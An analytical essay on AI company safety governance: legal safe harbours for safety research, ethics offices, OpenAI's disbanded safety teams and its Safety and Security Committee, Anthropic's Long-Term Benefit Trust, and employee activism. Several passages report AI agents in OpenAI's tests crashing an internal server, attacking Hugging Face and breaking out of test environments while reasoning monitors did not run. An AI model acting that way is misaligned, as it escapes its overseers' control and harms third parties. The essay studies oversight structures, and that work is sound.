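The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 partly addresses this problem for American hospitals. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organisation, and the other side in a lawsuit generally cannot obtain that analysis, though the patient's medical record stays available. A similar safe harbour for AI could protect a team's discussion of why a model failed, if the developer sent it to an approved body within a fixed time. It should not protect the test results, because a company could then shield its worst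 findings from disclosure by submitting them.

Legislators could also let developers show privileged documents to a regulator or an approved assessor without losing the privilege against everyone else. Banks can already do this with their supervisors. At present, a company that showed a lawyer's memo to METR could have to disclose the memo to people suing the company, which gives it a legitimate reason to refuse.

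Both measures may deprive people harmed by a model of evidence of what the company thought at the time. It would be fairer to protect only companies that acted on a finding. American courts already apply a related rule, under which plaintiffs generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent.

A legal duty to test would do more than a safe harbour to encourage research. If every frontier AI developer had to run certain tests and keep the results, skipping a test would break the law, and no company could gain an advantage by staying ignorant. Although the rules would have to specify the tests in some detail and would go out of date quickly, even a lawyer concerned only with liability would have to insist on the research and on an accurate record of it.

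## What authority safety teams have inside AI companies

An accurate log of safety findings doesn't require anyone to act on them, and neither do funding pools, outside reviews or protected dissent. A product head can read that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3 percent of conversations about suicide and still release it on schedule.

Independence can reduce an adviser's influence. A safety team that works apart from the engineers may first hear of a product when it is nearly finished and expensive to change. A team that shares an office with them hears about it earlier, but may come to care about the launch date as much as they do.

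### Interviews with ethics workers

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people whose job was to bring AI ethics into technology companies' products. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded measurable results, but the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers depended on. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds.

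*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews with 26 engineers, managers, researchers and others in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so within the previous three years. They had made some of their work routine by adding steps to the release process, standardising documentation and building tools that engineers could reuse. But these routines often failed to change the products. The interviewees had no authority over product teams, found it hard to explain harms that had not happened yet, and depended on support from senior managers.

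Ethics staff did persuade product teams by arguing that regulators would expect a change or that it would make the product better. If speech recognition fails for people with certain accents, for example, a product manager will probably accept that as a defect. Neither argument helps someone who objects to selling worker-monitoring software at all, if the software is legal and works well. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics".

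Both studies use small samples and rely on ethics workers' accounts of their own jobs. Product managers might have described the same disputes differently. The studies also date from before California's SB 53 took effect. If legal arguments were the ones that persuaded people, safety staff should have more influence now that the law is in force.

The law may also lead companies to make narrower promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two. The older framework applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally and commits the company to work with outside evaluators. The newer one mostly covers released models and states only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.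 OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer framework, so a safety researcher has legal backing mainly for the weaker set of promises.

### How to recognise a symbolic ethics office

An ethics office is symbolic if a company advertises it as promoting ethical conduct but it does not affect what the company does. Its members may be sincere and give thoughtful advice. Outsiders can rarely find out why a company set up such an office, so a practical test has to look at how the company behaves.

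In organisation theory, David Hickson and colleagues argued in 1971 that a department has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is central, meaning that other departments depend on its work. In 2025 philosophers applied this theory to ethics offices at AI developers and argued that an office that meets all three conditions to some degree is more than symbolic.

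An office that checks whether a hiring tool discriminates helps the company cope with uncertainty if its advice shapes design decisions whose effects are hard to predict. It is hard to replace if its members know enough about both ethics and machine learning to see which technical choices matter. It is central if the company cannot sell the tool until the office has finished its check. A quick way to apply the test is to ask what would stop if the company closed the office tomorrow. Google's 2019 council would have failed because its members were unpaid and the engineers could ignore their advice.

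The test measures how much power an office has, but not how the office uses it. If the whistleblowers' account of Meta is right, the lawyers who screened the company's research on children would have passed easily.

### The teams OpenAI disbanded

OpenAI has closed or dispersed several teams that worked on the dangers of AI or on the company's mission, although it disputes the most recent case.

| Team | Task | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
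|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI systems more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it | It was integrating the work across its research |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether the company and the world were ready for much more capable AI | OpenAI dispersed it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left | Other teams would take over the work |
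| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and reassigned its six or seven members | A routine reorganisation |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026 | It has not disbanded the team |

Superalignment's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left before OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time and, Fortune (2024) reported, accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Brundage left on better terms because he wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI said it supported his decision to do research outside the industry. Rosie Campbell, another former safety employee, testified for Elon Musk in the 2026 trial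 of his lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that her testimony suggested the company was not properly fulfilling its mission.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the Preparedness team's work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that strong research leaders in each area all reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. The two accounts of who does what are compatible, so the dispute is partly about wording. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but the *Financial Times* report implies that no single team now assesses the risks as a whole.

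OpenAI has a reasonable case for spreading safety staff across teams. The interview studies found that ethics workers get things done through relationships with product teams, and these are easier to build from inside the team. But a dispersed group has no leader who can object on its behalf, and its members answer to managers with other goals. Each specialist might also judge the risk in their own area acceptable while no one considers how the risks combine. Jain could assess the combined risk at OpenAI, if she has the time and staff.

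OpenAI kept releasing models after it closed the first three teams. By the closure test, this suggests the teams were not central to its work. But OpenAI may have moved the essential tasks elsewhere first, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### Four ways to give safety advice force

The most direct way to give a safety team authority is to let it delay a release. Requiring the team's signature makes a launch wait until the team has finished its tests. If the team can only object, somebody has to speak up to stop the launch, perhaps against the wishes of many colleagues. Chief executives usually want the power to overrule a delay. A company could allow this but require them to give the board their reasons in writing.

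A reporting line to the board helps when the head of safety's boss is also the person whose launch would suffer from a safety objection. EU banking law provides a similar safeguard by barring a bank from removing its head of risk management without prior approval from the board members who supervise its executives. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for its head of safety without waiting for legislation.

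A protected budget prevents managers from weakening a team by withholding resources. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Former staff later told Fortune that the team never got close to that share and that the company repeatedly refused its requests. No one outside management could enforce the promise, so specifying a percentage made little difference.

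The remaining structure is internal audit. Auditors are employees who check whether the company followed its own rules, such as whether staff ran the required tests and switched on the monitoring systems. They report to the board rather than to the managers they check, and they do not decide whether a model is safe. Jonas Schuett recommended this structure in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal audit might have helped at OpenAI, which acknowledged after the attack on Hugging Face that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An audit finds such gaps only if the company's rules require monitoring.

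### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after the company dissolved its Superalignment team. The committee was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became its chair. According to Fortune (2024), it also gained authority to delay a launch until OpenAI had addressed the committee's safety concerns.

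In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions, some of which Delaware News (2025) lists. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require safety measures and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

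The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. He also said that its requests for more data had held up other releases. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's authority than any policy document, and it suggests the committee has more power than the ethics boards at Geron and Advanced Cell Technology, which could not stop anything. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot judge whether it acted on the most serious risks.

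The committee consists of part-time directors, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the Foundation is a grant-making organisation. If so, the committee learns about problems mainly from the people it oversees.

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed cyber tests three days later, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Halting a release could not have prevented the attack, because it took place during testing. The committee also oversees model development,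 so it could have intervened earlier, but only if it had known about the warnings.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training and testing as its next model, Astra, approached the level of hacking ability defined as critical in the company's framework. It then promised to update the framework, which did not yet include any safeguards for models at that level. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

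The committee's members come from the Foundation's board, which also fills its own vacancies. Until September 2026, every director on that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. People responsible for the company's commercial success can therefore influence who serves on the committee. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, such as a change of control or mission, but not before replacing a committee member. The Foundation also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion. A long delay to an important model could reduce the value of that stake, and therefore the money the Foundation has for charity.

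Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September. The Foundation announced that he would observe the company's board without a vote. His appointment appears to satisfy another of the attorneys general's conditions, that by late October a second director serve only the Foundation. It also gives the committee an expert who has publicly criticised the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge them by behaviour they can verify.

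### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside body power over who sits on its board instead of over model releases. As the company described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some directors. The number it could elect was to grow in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

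Anthropic picked the first trustees, including Christiano, who left in 2024 for a government post. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a chief executive could not simply dismiss one. However, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders, whose interests the Trust is supposed to balance, can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe in case the experimental design went wrong.

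The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, including software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. These appointments don't show whether the trustees would remove a director who supported releasing a dangerous model.

Anthropic's trustees would probably have to act slowly. Under the 2024 version of the company's safety policy, executives who decided to release a model had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The trustees could object but not veto the release. Replacing directors might change later decisions, but probably not one due within days. OpenAI's committee is better placed to stop a particular model. Anthropic's trustees have more control over their own membership, and they could in time change who runs the company.

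### Staff acting together

Staff at AI companies have a source of power that most bioethicists lacked. A drug company can make a drug without its ethicist, and a hospital can run for months without one, but a frontier AI developer depends on a limited number of researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. Many safety researchers have the same skills as the people who build the models, so if they left, the company would lose those skills as well as their advice.

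Employees showed this power most clearly in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. About 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit, by the count in the forum comment *Just to clarify*. Altman returned five days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

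That revolt defeated the non-profit's board when the board tried to use its most important power. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened the price at which they were about to sell shares. Safety researchers may have been less keen on the letter. According to the same forum discussion, only five of the ten people who wrote an OpenAI paper on interpreting models had signed it, though ten people are too few to prove much.

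In 2026 OpenAI's staff opposed their leaders over Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns on AI policy. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had given it $25 million. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, employees pressed the head of global affairs about it at a tense meeting in May, and on 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the pressure, drawing on internal Slack messages. The employees' victory may have been incomplete, because one of the fund's operatives described OpenAI as a corporate funder with "a say", though the company says it neither funds nor directs the fund.

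A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later, not a slowdown now. An unofficial count, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), found 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI among the first 1,134 signatories. A total of 267 signed anonymously. Within a day, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, and the number from OpenAI eventually reached 394.

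The petition shows that many insiders share the concern, but it did not set staff against management. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore fairly safe, and we can't infer from it what would happen if 394 employees demanded that OpenAI cancel a release.

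The petition may still have changed what executives were willing to say. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked the shift to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of test environments. With so many causes, it is impossible to say how much the petition contributed.

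Protests by Google's staff have also had mixed results. In 2018 thousands protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The protest over Timnit Gebru's departure did not bring her back. When staff held sit-ins in 2024 over a cloud contract with Israel, Google dismissed about 50 people.

### Whether collective action can replace formal protection

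Collective action works best on issues everyone in the company can see, such as a chief executive's dismissal or a political donation, but many safety problems are confidential. If a researcher finds that an unreleased model can help make a weapon, she can't gather 400 signatures without spreading the finding to people who shouldn't have it. She needs someone with authority whom she can tell privately, and protection if her report annoys that person.

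Colleagues may also fail to protect the people who organise them. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had coined the term "pacing", according to Korbak and colleagues. A petition using her term drew 394 signatures, but that did not get her a hearing, whatever the reason for her dismissal.

American labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even without a union. It does not cover supervisors, who include many senior researchers. Staff who petition about the speed of AI development would have to show that the issue is connected to their own interests as employees, and they could not count on a quick ruling.

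Pressure from insiders can, however, help create formal rules. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a judge for permission to argue against the company's restructuring, and Fortune reported that several of them also signed an open letter to the attorneys general. Six months later the attorneys general obtained their conditions, including the committee's power to halt releases. Many others had lobbied them, so the former employees deserve only part of the credit. Unlike the effect of a petition, the committee's power lasts even when staff are busy, divided or afraid.

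The staff's bargaining power may not last either. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Even if that takes several years, each step towards it makes researchers easier to replace and their threats to resign less worrying. While the company still needs people to build its models, employees are more likely to get a fixed safety budget, a right to a hearing or a head of safety whom only the board can remove.
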